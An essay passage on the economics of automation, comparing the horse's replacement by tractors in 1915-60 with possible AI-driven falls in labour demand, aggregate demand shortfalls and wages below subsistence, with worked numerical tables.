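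| | City and mine animals | Farm animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland released, 1915–30 | 12 million acres | 16 million acres | 28 million acres |
| Yearly value at $19 an acre | $230 million | $300 million | $530 million |
| Share of farm cash receipts | 2.1% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Share of net farm income | 3.8% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Share of national income | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Only the city and mine column clearly shows lost sales. Those sales were about 2% of farmers' receipts, enough to hurt in a bad year but far too little to cause a depression. Farmers had grown most of the feed in the farm column for their own animals, so no longer needing it was largely a saving. They could use the land to grow something to sell, although they now had to buy fuel. Horse feed was an intermediate input, so it was never counted separately in GDP.

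The price of feed is the weakest assumption here, but even doubling it would raise the total to only about 1.3% of national income. The loss would still have been fairly small if the change had happened faster. At the same prices, all the cropland that fed horses and mules in 1915 produced feed worth about $1.8 billion a year, a little over 2% of national income.

Farmers could also lose because extra produce lowers the price of everything they sell, not just the part that horses used to eat, and the table leaves out this loss. The 28 million released acres were about 8% of the 365 million acres in crops at the end of the war. If they added 8% to the food and fibre on sale, and each extra 1% cut prices by 2%, which is a harsh assumption, farm prices would have fallen by about 15% and farmers' receipts by 8 or 9%. Farmers would have lost around $1 billion a year, or a little over 1% of national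 income.

A loss of this size could explain much of why farm produce still bought 13% less in 1926 than before the war. But the calculation assumes that nothing else changed. The US population grew by more than a fifth between 1915 and 1930, which by itself should have been enough to absorb the extra food. And most of the $1 billion stayed in the economy, because customers saved on food what farmers lost through lower prices.

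On these figures, the loss of the feed market was a real burden on farmers but a small one for the country as a whole. It seems fair to call the loss a "contributing factor" in the "present economic situation" of 1933, but calling it a "main" one is hard to defend, whether "situation" meant the farm slump or the Depression.

### New work, credit and fuel

The motor vehicles that ruined the feed trade also created many jobs. Smith cites an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, that the car created 7.5 million American jobs between 1910 and 1950 and destroyed 623,000. The net gain of 6.9 million equalled 11% of the workforce in 1950. It includes people who built cars, serviced them, or used motor vehicles to move passengers and goods.

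The losses were concentrated in trades that had depended on the horse. According to Microsoft, the country had 13,800 carriage makers in 1890 and 90 in 1920. McKinsey's net estimate shows that people moved into new occupations on a very large scale. It does not measure how much the car raised total employment, because many of those mechanics and truck drivers would have found other work if nobody had invented the car.

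It also leaves out the effect of tractors on farm workers. Olmstead and Rhode use government estimates that tractors saved 1.7 billion hours of farm work in 1944 compared with 1917–21, equivalent to about 850,000 full-time workers. People had spent nearly half of those hours looking after horses and mules. By 1960 the saving had reached at least 1.7 million workers, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that there would have been nearly a million more farms without the tractor.

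Cars also changed how people borrowed. By 1924, buyers paid for three-quarters of cars in instalments, and car loans soon made up more than half of the instalment credit retailers gave. Credit helped people buy cars before they had saved the money, so lenders supported demand for the cars that were replacing horses.

On farms, spending moved from feed to fuel and machinery. Farmers could grow feed for their horses but had to buy fuel for their tractors. The Horse Association of America blamed this loss of self-sufficiency for many farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode find that the cost was fairly modest, at least later on. In 1955, farmers spent $2.2 billion on tractors, about 6% of all their production and living expenses, and half of that went to fuel and lubricants. In return, they could do the work on time and with less hired help.

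The Unbroken Window asks why Americans didn't spend more on better food, and make farmers richer too, if cars and related industries had made them richer. Nourse had largely answered this in 1929. The people who made cars and refined gasoline did buy food, he wrote, but most of their extra spending went to other things. Higher wages paid for more food processing, shops and services, without adding much to what farmers sold. Someone who gets a raise may buy bread from a bakery instead of baking it, but the loaf takes about the same amount of wheat.

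### How long the recovery took, and for whom

The loss of the feed market did not hold back national economic growth. Output grew quickly through most of the 1920s, while city horses disappeared and farmers complained with good reason. The Depression then interrupted that growth, but a feed loss worth under 1% of national income, spread over fifteen years, cannot have caused it.

The gains went to city people first. Nourse quotes the agricultural economist John D. Black, who compared incomes in the mid-1920s with those of 1919–20. Factory workers' pay bought 16% more, while farmers were 19% worse off. Food buyers also gained from low crop prices. Because 1919–20 was an exceptionally good time for farmers, the comparison exaggerates their long-run decline, but the difference between the two groups is still large.

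Farmers waited about twenty years, until the Second World War, for the prices they received to return to their 1910–14 level relative to the prices they paid. By then many had lost their land, and the government had been paying others to plant less since 1933. People who left farming in the 1920s or the 1940s could usually find work in a city, but in the early 1930s there was little work for them anywhere. Those who stayed on larger farms with tractors eventually did well, but they were a shrinking part of the rural population.

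The history of feed supports the claim that the economy kept running, as long as "the economy" means the national total. For farmers, though, losing the horse feed market made an already bad slump harder to get out of, even though the loss was only roughly 2% of sales, came gradually and left them with useful land.

The US population rose from about 100 million in 1915 to 180 million in 1960, and farmers fed most of the additional people from roughly the same amount of cropland, using higher yields and the acres that had once fed horses. Nearly all of these new customers lived on their own or someone else's wages. Nourse noticed this dependence in the middle of the farm slump, when he wrote that the one thing in farmers' favour was that industrial workers at home were "rather fully employed at comparatively good wages".

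## Whether an economy can sell its output after most people stop earning

If the consumer argument is right, output could keep growing even without the wages that the farmers' customers earned.

### Who keeps the money

A farmer grows grain worth $100 a year and feeds $20 of it to his plough horses. He sells the other $80, which is also what the farm adds to GDP, because feed is an intermediate input. He then buys a tractor that burns $10 of fuel a year. If grain prices hold, he sells all $100 of grain and has $90 left after fuel, out of which he must pay for the tractor. He keeps the saving because the horses' feed was his cost.

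An employer who replaces a worker also keeps the saving, but most of the wage used to come back to firms as household spending.

Suppose a whole economy has an output of 100, of which workers get 60 in wages and owners get 40 in profit. The workers' 60% is close to the actual labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The workers spend all their wages on consumer goods. The owners consume 20 and invest 20 in new buildings and machines, so total spending is 100 and everything sells. Now suppose machines take over all the work and could still produce 100. Wages fall to zero, and whatever firms earn goes to the owners. The table shows some possible outcomes.

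| | Workers consume | Owners consume | Investment | Government buys | Output sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with wages of 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Owners live as before and invest the rest | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Owners still consume half their income and invest half | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Government taxes owners 60 and buys goods | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Government taxes owners 60 and gives it to former workers | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
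| Owners consume half their income, but investment stays at 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Selling 100 of goods creates 100 of income, so there is always enough income to buy all the output. In the last row, though, the owners don't want to use it all. They would consume 50 and firms would invest 20, leaving 30 unsold. Firms would then cut production to 70. The owners' income would fall to 70 and their consumption to 35, so 15 would still go unsold. Firms would keep cutting production until output reached 40. The owners would then earn 40, as they did when they had a workforce to pay, so replacing everybody wouldn't have raised their income.

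Horses could never have caused a gap like this, because their feed was worth only about 2% of national income, while the workers in this example buy 60% of the economy's output.

### Why demand might collapse

Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, gives the popular version of the worry in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026). He expects AI to destroy millions of jobs and leave most people too poor to buy what it makes. He writes that he often asks people who work in AI the title question, and that they have no answer. He also expects profits to go to ever fewer owners, but he doesn't ask what the owners would do with them.

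In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, Stiefenhofer (2025) concludes that demand collapses once AI has pushed wages to zero. His equations cover production and pay but not spending by owners, so he asserts the fall in demand without deriving it.

The traditional reply to such worries is that supply creates its own demand, a principle known as Say's law after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who set it out in 1803. Kotlikoff explains it with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. Each produces in order to trade with the other, so what they supply is also what they can offer in exchange. But if neither is sure that the other will buy, both may give up and pick wild berries for a living. Kotlikoff thinks automation causes a different kind of demand shortage, because people who have lost good jobs have less to trade.

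Someone still has to be unwilling to spend, though, and in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* the economist Alex Imas argues that it would be the owners. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where everybody lives on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and the owners still want only 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but most of them stand idle.

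His numerical version starts with an output of 100 and a labour share of 60%. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners 20 cents, and people also spend 38 regardless of their income. AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. The lower prices raise this fixed spending only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls by almost 48%. The example doesn't explain how people with hardly any income would pay for their part of the 40.

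The result depends heavily on the small increase from 38 to 40. If lower prices and new products doubled the fixed part instead, output would fall by less than 1%. With an increase to only 40, output would start to shrink once the labour share fell below about 57%, so the labour share would not have to collapse for this to happen. These figures leave out investment. When Imas adds it, investment must rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. He considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. He thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably act first.

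Reich hopes the heads of AI companies will realise how much they need customers with money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that realising this would not be enough. Suppose a worker earns $100 and an AI system can do the job for $30, which saves the firm $70. In the paper's illustration, the worker makes up 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of this and its rivals lose the rest. Every firm has the same incentive, and in an industry with very many firms they automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits. If the lost sales are larger than the saving and every job is equally easy to automate, the firms replace every worker and all end up poorer.

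The basic version of this model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. That is reasonable for one industry, since the owner of a restaurant chain would spend little of the extra profit on its meals, but much less so for a whole economy, where the yacht or factory the owner buys instead also counts as demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks when owners spend some of their profits in the industry, though it doesn't generally disappear.

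In Kotlikoff's own model, from "Robots Are Us" (written with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs), young people earn wages, save part of them and live on the savings when they are old. Their savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. When software starts to last longer, programmers at first earn more and the economy booms. Then old code accumulates, firms need fewer programmers and wages fall. The next generation saves less, so there are fewer machines and buildings to use with the code. The old don't make up for this because they spend what they have before they die.

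In one simulation that Imas reports, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. But when people save much more of their pay, the same technology leaves everyone permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to respond.

Kotlikoff calls this deficient demand too, arguing that the young can't afford to "demand" enough capital. But it is almost the opposite of what happens on the island, where output falls because owners save more than anyone will invest. In "Robots Are Us" it falls because people save too little. An economy can hardly have both problems at once, and as Imas notes, the remedies differ. The first requires giving income to people who will spend it, and the second requires giving it to people who will save it. A prediction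 that lost wages will shrink the economy is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which problem is meant.

### A mass market without a middle class

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, a discussion paper for the labour economics institute IZA, Saint-Paul (2025) examines what firms produce once many of their customers have become poorer. He makes two main assumptions. The first is that everyone buys goods in the same order of need, one unit of each, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. The second is that mass production is profitable only with enough customers. Anyone can make any good by an old method that takes a lot of ordinary labour. A modern method takes less of it but needs a fixed staff of skilled workers, however few units the firm sells. For each good, one owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an "oligarch", controls the modern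 method.

This example uses figures chosen to fit his equations. Every good sells for $1 a unit. The old method takes $1 of ordinary labour per unit. The modern method takes 50 cents, plus about $13 for skilled staff for each type of good, however many units are made. All 100 workers earn $10 for ordinary labour, and the 40 skilled workers earn $5 more. So everyone buys one unit of each of the first ten goods, and only the skilled workers buy goods 11 to 15. With the modern method, the maker of any of the first ten goods has 100 customers and makes a profit of about $37, while the maker of good 14 has 40 customers and makes about $7.

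AI then replaces the skilled staff. Each owner would gladly take this saving, but workers no longer earn anything for their skills, so all 100 now have $10 and buy nothing beyond the tenth good. Profit rises from $37 to $50 for makers of basic goods, while makers of goods 11 to 15 lose all their customers. The last column of the table shows what happens when a tax takes half of all profits and the money is shared equally among the workers.

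| | Before AI | AI, no transfers | AI, half of profits shared out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Transfers to workers | $0 | $0 | $333 |
| Profits owners keep | $400 | $500 | $333 |
| Total spending | $1,600 | $1,500 | $1,667 |
| Number of goods in mass production | 15 | 10 | 13 |

Despite the paper's title, everything in this example is sold. The owners spend their $500 on many different luxuries, each of which sells too few units for mass production. Half of all ordinary labour now goes into making these things by the old, less efficient method, up from 40% before, so total output falls. Sharing out half the profits raises output above its original level, because workers spend the money on goods that firms can mass-produce, which creates more profit to share out.

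Saint-Paul then asks which policy the owners would choose if they controlled the government. Suppose one owner decides alone. A maker of basic goods wants AI and no transfers, since everyone can afford the product anyway. The maker of good 13 also wants AI, but with a tax of about 46% on profits, just enough for workers to afford that good. If the state cannot collect that much, this owner would rather block AI and keep the skilled workers in their jobs. Saint-Paul calls this policy "post-Fordism" and compares it to Henry Ford paying higher wages.

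The outcome changes if owners compete by offering money to politicians, because the policy with the highest total profits then wins. In the example, that policy is AI with no transfers, which raises total profits from $400 to $500. The makers of basic goods gain $133 between them and can easily outbid the other owners, who lose $33. The makers of basic goods would switch sides only if they expected a tax on profits of more than about 27%, since blocking AI would then leave them with more. If the tax were above about a third, the owners' total profits would be higher without AI, so the side that wants to block it would win. Saint-Paul adds that owners who value being in business for its own sake would pay more to block AI, which could also reverse the result.

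So some business owners need a middle class, but in this model the owners as a group earn more without one. The model doesn't go as far as the consumer argument, because ordinary workers keep their jobs and their $10, and the mass market for the first ten goods depends on that. If ordinary labour also lost its value and there were no transfers, there would be no mass market, and the owners could sell only to one another.

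### What owners and machines could buy

According to the Commonweal essay, owners could not live off selling to one another, and their income would depend on customers who had some kind of non-market income. But owners can sell each other energy, land, rockets and computing power. The first table requires only that their purchases add up to 100.

Whether a purchase for a machine adds to final demand depends mostly on how long what is bought lasts. A company that buys a server to use for several years is investing, and the server counts in GDP. The electricity that runs it is an intermediate input, like oats for a working horse. Computing services that the company rents by the hour are also intermediate inputs, but the same services count as consumption if a household rents them to plan a holiday. Suppose a power station sells $10 of electricity to a data centre, which sells $30 of computing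 to a robot factory, which sells $50 of robots to a mine. The sales total $90, but GDP rises by $50, the value of the robots.

Firms' sales to each other could double without adding to GDP if nobody ended up with more goods or capital. Reich cites about $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of 2026, but buying an existing company changes its owner without adding to GDP.

In principle, output can grow very fast with little human consumption. Suppose machines worth 300 produce output worth 100 a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If the owners consume 20 and invest 80, then 30 of the investment replaces worn-out machines and 50 adds new ones. The stock grows to 350, and next year's output is about 117. If people consumed 70 instead, only 30 would be left to invest and output would not grow. For growth to continue, machines must also supply the energy, minerals and everything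 else that more machines need. GDP can be misleading because it includes replacements. An economy that made machines worth 100 a year, all to replace ones that wore out, would have a GDP of 100 but no consumption and no growth in its stock of machines.

Mao thinks firms could go on like this indefinitely, but he points out that past attempts failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all grew quickly for a time through investment and government spending, and each boom ended. He suggests that high unemployment alongside strong growth, and a falling share of household consumption in GDP, would be warning signs that AI was making such a boom last.

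Someone also has to want all this capital. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas says the economy would shrink only if rich people reached a hard limit on their spending and also did not invest the rest. Patel finds it crazy to suppose nobody would want more data centres in a world with such capable machines. He cites Mark Zuckerberg, who could take his wealth out of Meta as dividends and spend it, but prefers to let the company build.

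In the same interview, the economist Phil Trammell adds that only a few people need to feel this way. Those who never tire of accumulating capital save more than everyone else, so in the long run they own most of it. In the past, their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas objects that most people want wealth partly for admiration, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Nobody can settle this with current data, but demand for capital seems much less likely to run out than demand for coconuts.

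Trammell also raises a problem with measuring such growth. The number of robots could multiply each year while the price of a robot fell even faster. The total value of the robots would then fall, and GDP might grow much more slowly than the number of robots.

Governments are the third possible buyer. A government can tax owners and add to final demand directly by buying weapons, roads or hospitals, or it can pay the money to households, who add to demand when they spend it. If it can collect the tax, either approach can close the gap between output and demand, regardless of what the owners want.

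### A slump or a different kind of economy

When demand falls short, machines and people stand idle although they could produce more. This can happen even if owners would invest on slightly better terms. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) study how much interest rates can help. In their numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. They assume that workers spend all they earn, while capitalists like to hold wealth for its own sake.

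If interest rates don't change, output falls by about 7% when it could have risen by 10%. Capitalists earn as much as before, and workers bear the whole loss. The last row of the first table shows the same pattern in a far more extreme case. But if the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the economy booms, starting with investment in the new machines. Workers consume less at first, but eventually more than they did before AI.

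Fornaro and Wolf think prices may rise quickly at first, because firms need fewer workers and will employ them all only if wages fall relative to prices. Later, when the investment boom is over, the interest rate needed to keep everyone employed may be below zero. Central banks can't go far below zero, so the economy could stay depressed for a long time. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment, which raises workers' pay and lowers firms' costs. They stress that they are not predicting a slump, and their figures for AI are guesses. They consider only a three-point fall in the labour share. If it fell to nothing, there would be no workers to keep employed, and a central bank could at best keep machines in full use.

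According to Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), the investment firm Citadel says a lasting fall in demand would require, among other things, much faster adoption of AI, machines doing nearly all work, no response from government and hardly any new investment to absorb savings. The last condition has not been met so far. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that companies racing to be first with AI products are spending heavily on data centres, servers and research, which creates demand for materials and workers. But Reich has a point here, because these companies are investing in the expectation of finding customers. If they stopped expecting that, investment could fall just when the economy needed more of it.

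Interest rates can't do much about a lasting change in what the economy produces. In Saint-Paul's example without transfers, every worker has a job and every good is sold, but the economy makes more luxuries and fewer ordinary goods because that is what people with money want. A lower interest rate would not give ordinary families more to spend on the eleventh good, whereas a transfer would. If the consumer argument is right, firms still find buyers but gradually stop making things for everyone else, which is different from the slump people usually have in mind when they ask who will buy everything.

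### Who eats when the economy runs

The consumer argument can therefore hold for people, but under stricter conditions than for horses. Machines must be able to do the work without the people who have stopped earning. The income that once went to wages must reach people who will spend or invest nearly all of it every year. During the change, central banks or governments must make up for any shortfall in spending before firms lose confidence and stop investing. Factories that served ordinary households must also be able to switch to other products without losing too much of the advantage of mass production. All of this is possible, but the history of horses is evidence for only a small part of it, because the people who bought the farmers' crops mostly went on earning, even during the 1920s farm slump.

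The conditions also leave out the former workers. In both the second and fifth rows of the first table, output, and therefore GDP, is 100 and the owners consume 20. But the workers consume nothing in the second row and 60 in the fifth, the same amount as when they had jobs. Imas similarly writes that we should not look for AI's effects on welfare in the GDP figures.

Cheap goods would help only people who have some money. Imas expects prices to stay above zero even if labour costs nothing, because energy, land and raw materials would still be scarce. Some people will presumably still earn a little. Trammell is fairly optimistic about those with savings. He argues that if machines become productive enough to replace most workers, the return on capital should be high or the price of machine-made goods should fall quickly, so even modest savings could soon buy a lot. Someone with no savings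 and no wage would need a transfer to buy anything.

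## Whether human wages could fall below the cost of living

How many people would need a transfer depends on how low wages can go. Economists usually answer this question with comparative advantage. In a 2015 paper, the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth called it nonsensical to suppose robots could have a comparative advantage over people in everything. They are right by definition, because if using a machine for one task means giving up less other output than using a person, using it for some other task must mean giving up more. They expected most workers to keep useful tasks, though they thought governments might have to top up some people's wages.

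DeLong's World Economic Forum article *What would "peak human" look like?* substitutes oats for wages. In it, he wished that the work he was responding to had discussed "peak horse", the point in the 1910s when the number of American horses stopped growing. He rewrote a sentence from that work as "most horses will still have useful tasks to perform", which would have sounded sensible in 1915. The number of horses fell anyway, because an additional horse was no longer worth the cost of its feed and care.

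DeLong also gives a reason to doubt that past experience will repeat itself. Every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human mind to guide it, so new machines created mental work as they replaced physical work. A machine that can guide itself doesn't need a person to do that mental work.

### A fifth of a tractor

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, states the case for comparative advantage as a formula. Let w be the hourly wage and L a worker's hourly output at some task. Let c be the cost of a unit of computing power and A what AI produces with it. Firms use people for the task when w/L is less than c/A, that is, when people cost less per unit of output. If AI gets better at everything, A rises and people lose tasks. But firms then want more computing and less labour, so wages fall relative to the cost of computing until people are again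 cheaper for some tasks.

The horse and tractor from the earlier example show why this may not be enough. When the horse ploughs one acre, it frees a fifth of the tractor's day, in which the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the extra hauling brings in $1, but the horse costs $1.20 to keep.

If farmers can buy as many tractors as they like, competition pushes the price of hauling down to what it costs by tractor. If a tractor costs $5 a day and hauls 50 ton-miles, the price is 10 cents per ton-mile, and the work of a horse that hauls 10 ton-miles a day is worth $1. If the tractor's cost falls to $2.50 a day, the price falls to 5 cents and the horse's work is worth 50 cents. The horse hauls as much as before and keeps its comparative advantage, but it can never earn more than a fifth of what a tractor costs, because a tractor does the same work in a fifth of a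 day.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result for people. In this model, AI can do all economically valuable work, and as computing power grows, wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work, or what that computing could earn elsewhere. People could still earn a good wage if their work takes a great deal of computing to reproduce, but not if it takes very little, even if they have a clear comparative advantage.

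Hendrickson admits that comparative advantage is little comfort if it leaves everyone at subsistence. People may also fare badly well above that level. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to the writer David Oks, argues that pay and bargaining power can get worse while everybody has a job, so Oks could be right that people will keep a comparative advantage but wrong that ordinary people needn't worry.

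Wages therefore depend on how scarce computing power remains. Noah Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that it could remain very scarce. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value when it does a doctor's work for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's work. Its owner would give up $1,000 by using it on patients, so the human doctor keeps the job.

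This works only while computing is expensive. If suppliers add capacity until the same unit rents for $500, a patient gains $500 by choosing the AI but at most $200 by choosing the human doctor, even if the doctor charges nothing.

Noah Smith replies that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for computing, which would keep its price up. He also points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, but a more expensive factory can still make cheaper computing if it makes enough of it. Smith says only that good wages are possible. They would depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a legal limit on data centres. Without one, he thinks AI could outbid people for energy and land.

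### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

Tractors helped to halve the real price of hay, which made horses cheaper to feed. Noah Smith argues that horses still became too expensive to keep because the important costs were city land for stables and people to look after them, and both had more profitable uses once there were motor vehicles.

Smith gives no figures for this, but farm records from the time do. Adams (1926), in *Cost of Work Horses on California Farms*, calculated the full cost of keeping 812 work horses in 1922. The table shows the averages for the 665 horses on dairy and field-crop farms. The last column shows what the cost would be if feed cost half as much and the horse were free.

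| Yearly cost of a work horse | 1922 | Half-price feed, free horse |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | $89.80 | $44.90 |
| Feeding, cleaning and other chores | $22.52 | $22.52 |
| Shelter, harness and equipment | $18.38 | $18.38 |
| Taxes, shoeing and veterinary care | $6.47 | $6.47 |
| Interest, depreciation and deaths | $26.41 | $0 |
| Total | $163.58 | $92.27 |

Halving the price of feed would have cut the yearly cost by 27%. If the horse had also been free, the farmer would still have paid 56% of the original cost. The price of a horse could fall to zero, much as Hendrickson expects wages to fall, and the farmer would still have had to pay for everything else.

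On farms, though, shelter and care are only part of the answer. Together with equipment they cost $41 a year, and even if that had doubled, half-price feed would have more than offset the increase. This may not have been true of city stables. The value of a farm horse's work must also have fallen, because tractors did the same work for less. Ford cut the price of a Fordson by more than a third in January 1922 alone, according to Olmstead and Rhode, and later tractors could do more jobs.

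When a tractor took over the ploughing, each hour the horse spent on other jobs also became more expensive, because the horse ate whether it worked or not. Adams calculated that an hour of its work cost 7.7 cents if it worked 2,250 hours a year, but 22.9 cents if it worked 750. People face the same problem if AI takes half their hours, because their rent stays the same.

### Would AI make people cheaper to keep?

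DeLong saw some hope that machines would reduce the price of goods faster than the value of the typical worker's labour. Suppose somebody needs $40 a day to live, of which $25 goes on things AI could make cheaper and $15 on land and energy. If AI cuts the $25 by 80%, this person needs only $20 a day and can live on half as much pay. But if data centres and robots also double the price of land and energy, the person needs $35, only $5 less than before.

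AI could cut living costs more broadly than the tractor cut the cost of keeping a horse. The tractor made oats cheaper but couldn't clean a stable, while AI might make medical advice, teaching and eventually building cheaper too. But AI itself is getting cheaper much faster than food or housing ever has. *Economic impact of AI*, on the research group Epoch AI's website, lists an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Where AI can do a whole job, what people can charge for doing it would probably fall faster than their cost of living.

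A horse's owner had to pay for its upkeep all year or get rid of it, whereas an employer pays a person only for the hours worked. People with savings, a pension or a partner who earns can also accept a job that doesn't cover the cost of living. So if wages fell below subsistence, some people might still work, but nobody could live on the pay alone.

### Barnett's extra workers

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the mathematical case for such wages. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in all work, including any new tasks that come up. He starts from a standard equation for total output:

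Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market the wage equals labour's marginal product, which is:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

Since a is less than 1, more labour means lower wages unless capital or technology grows too. Barnett treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so every extra AI worker adds to labour, L.

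The table uses illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital. The remaining 0.1 is for land, whose supply is fixed. Output and wages both start at 100.

| What changes | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| AI multiplies labour by 10 | 398 | 40 |
| Labour and capital both grow tenfold | 794 | 79 |
| The same, and technology doubles | 1,589 | 159 |
| Labour and capital both grow a millionfold | 25 million | 25 |

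Barnett worries that in the short run, as in the second row, the supply of AI could grow much faster than railways or factories, leaving too little equipment for all the new workers. He thinks AI might well prevent this by speeding up construction and invention, as in the fourth row, and that wages could rise for many years.

In the long run he expects something more like the last row, because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding workers and machines only leaves less land and energy for each of them.

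Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger limited how far wages could fall. If they dropped below subsistence, people died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. AI would remove this limit, because it needs only hardware and energy and could keep working for less than the cost of a person's food. Similarly, horses did not become more valuable as their numbers fell, because tractors took over their work.

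Barnett puts the chance that wages crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are his own guesses, since the equation contains no dates. The equation also makes his long-run danger look remote. If wages start at 20 times subsistence and there is no new technology, the exponents in the table imply that labour and capital would each have to grow about ten-trillion-fold before wages fell to subsistence. If only labour grew, it would have to grow about 1,800-fold.

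A wage crash within 20 years would therefore probably require AI to multiply far faster than the equipment it works with, or land and energy to be much harder to replace than the equation assumes. A crash would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise even as wages collapse, because people would have other income.

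### A horse can't drive a tractor

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) rejects the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for people. If it were, an AI system that did the work of 10 software engineers would also have to do the work of exactly 10 mechanics or 10 piano teachers. Even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes for each other. When AI is much better at some tasks than others, an extra person frees AI to do what it does best, so people produce more when there is more AI. Tabarrok acknowledges that their pay can still fall if the price of what they produce falls faster than their output rises.

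Early engines weren't about 100 times better than horses at everything, which he thinks is part of why horses lost their work. Olmstead and Rhode point out that early tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses, which delayed the replacement of horses but didn't prevent it. The tractor in the example is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, and the horse still isn't worth its upkeep.

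Tabarrok's example has the same weakness. He imagines an AI worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. If it costs $4 an hour to run and anyone can rent another copy, a human economist can't charge more than $2. Uneven abilities protect wages when AI is expensive or can't do some things at all.

His stronger point is that people can use new technology and capital, whereas horses "can't drive a tractor". Farmers still make a living although food has become much cheaper, because machines let each of them grow far more. Similarly, he expects people to move into running research labs or companies staffed by AI. He also expects the owners of AI to spend some of their money on human services, which depends more on buyers' tastes than on production.

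But an investor can buy either equipment for a worker or a machine that works alone. Suppose output per worker rises with the cube root of the equipment each worker has, and machines that work alone become four times as productive per dollar. Investors then shift capital from workers' equipment to these machines until both earn the same return. Each worker ends up with an eighth as much equipment and half the wage, however much capital the economy has. An advance that doubled workers' own productivity would restore the old wage. So new technology raises wages only if the technology that helps workers improves fast enough relative to the technology that replaces them.

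AI workers are also easy to copy. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, while starting another copy of an AI model takes minutes if a chip is available. If AI turns out to be slightly cheaper at some new job, copies could fill it before many people had learned to do it. Hendrickson objects that every new agent needs computing power and so raises the price of that power. It does at first, but a high price also attracts suppliers. For example, the number of US tractor makers rose from 6 in 1905 to 186 in 1921, according to Olmstead and Rhode.

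Tabarrok worries most about a future in which AI's intelligence stalls while robots improve. Fairly expensive robots with roughly human abilities could then replace many workers without making society much richer or producing much new technology. He considers this possible but unlikely.

### When people would become horses

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) asks what is still scarce once AI is cheap. In his model, work consists of solving problems, each worth 1 when solved. People differ in the share of problems they can solve, and AI can solve a share z. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person or an AI for help, which takes some of the helper's time. The table shows who gets paid in each of his three regimes.

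| | Computing is scarce | Computing is plentiful and AI works alone | Computing is plentiful but AI needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for a unit of AI | z | 0 | 0 |
| Price of a problem to work on | 0 | z | 0 |
| What happens to workers | All have work; those who know less than AI use it as a helper | Those who know less than AI lose their jobs | All have work, and their wages move closer together |

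When computing is scarce, people earn money by saving it. A worker who solves a problem without AI's help frees the AI for other work. When computing is plentiful and AI can work alone, nobody needs to save it, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems, perhaps a firm with customers or exclusive data. People who know more than AI can still handle the cases it gets wrong, but there are fewer such people as AI improves.

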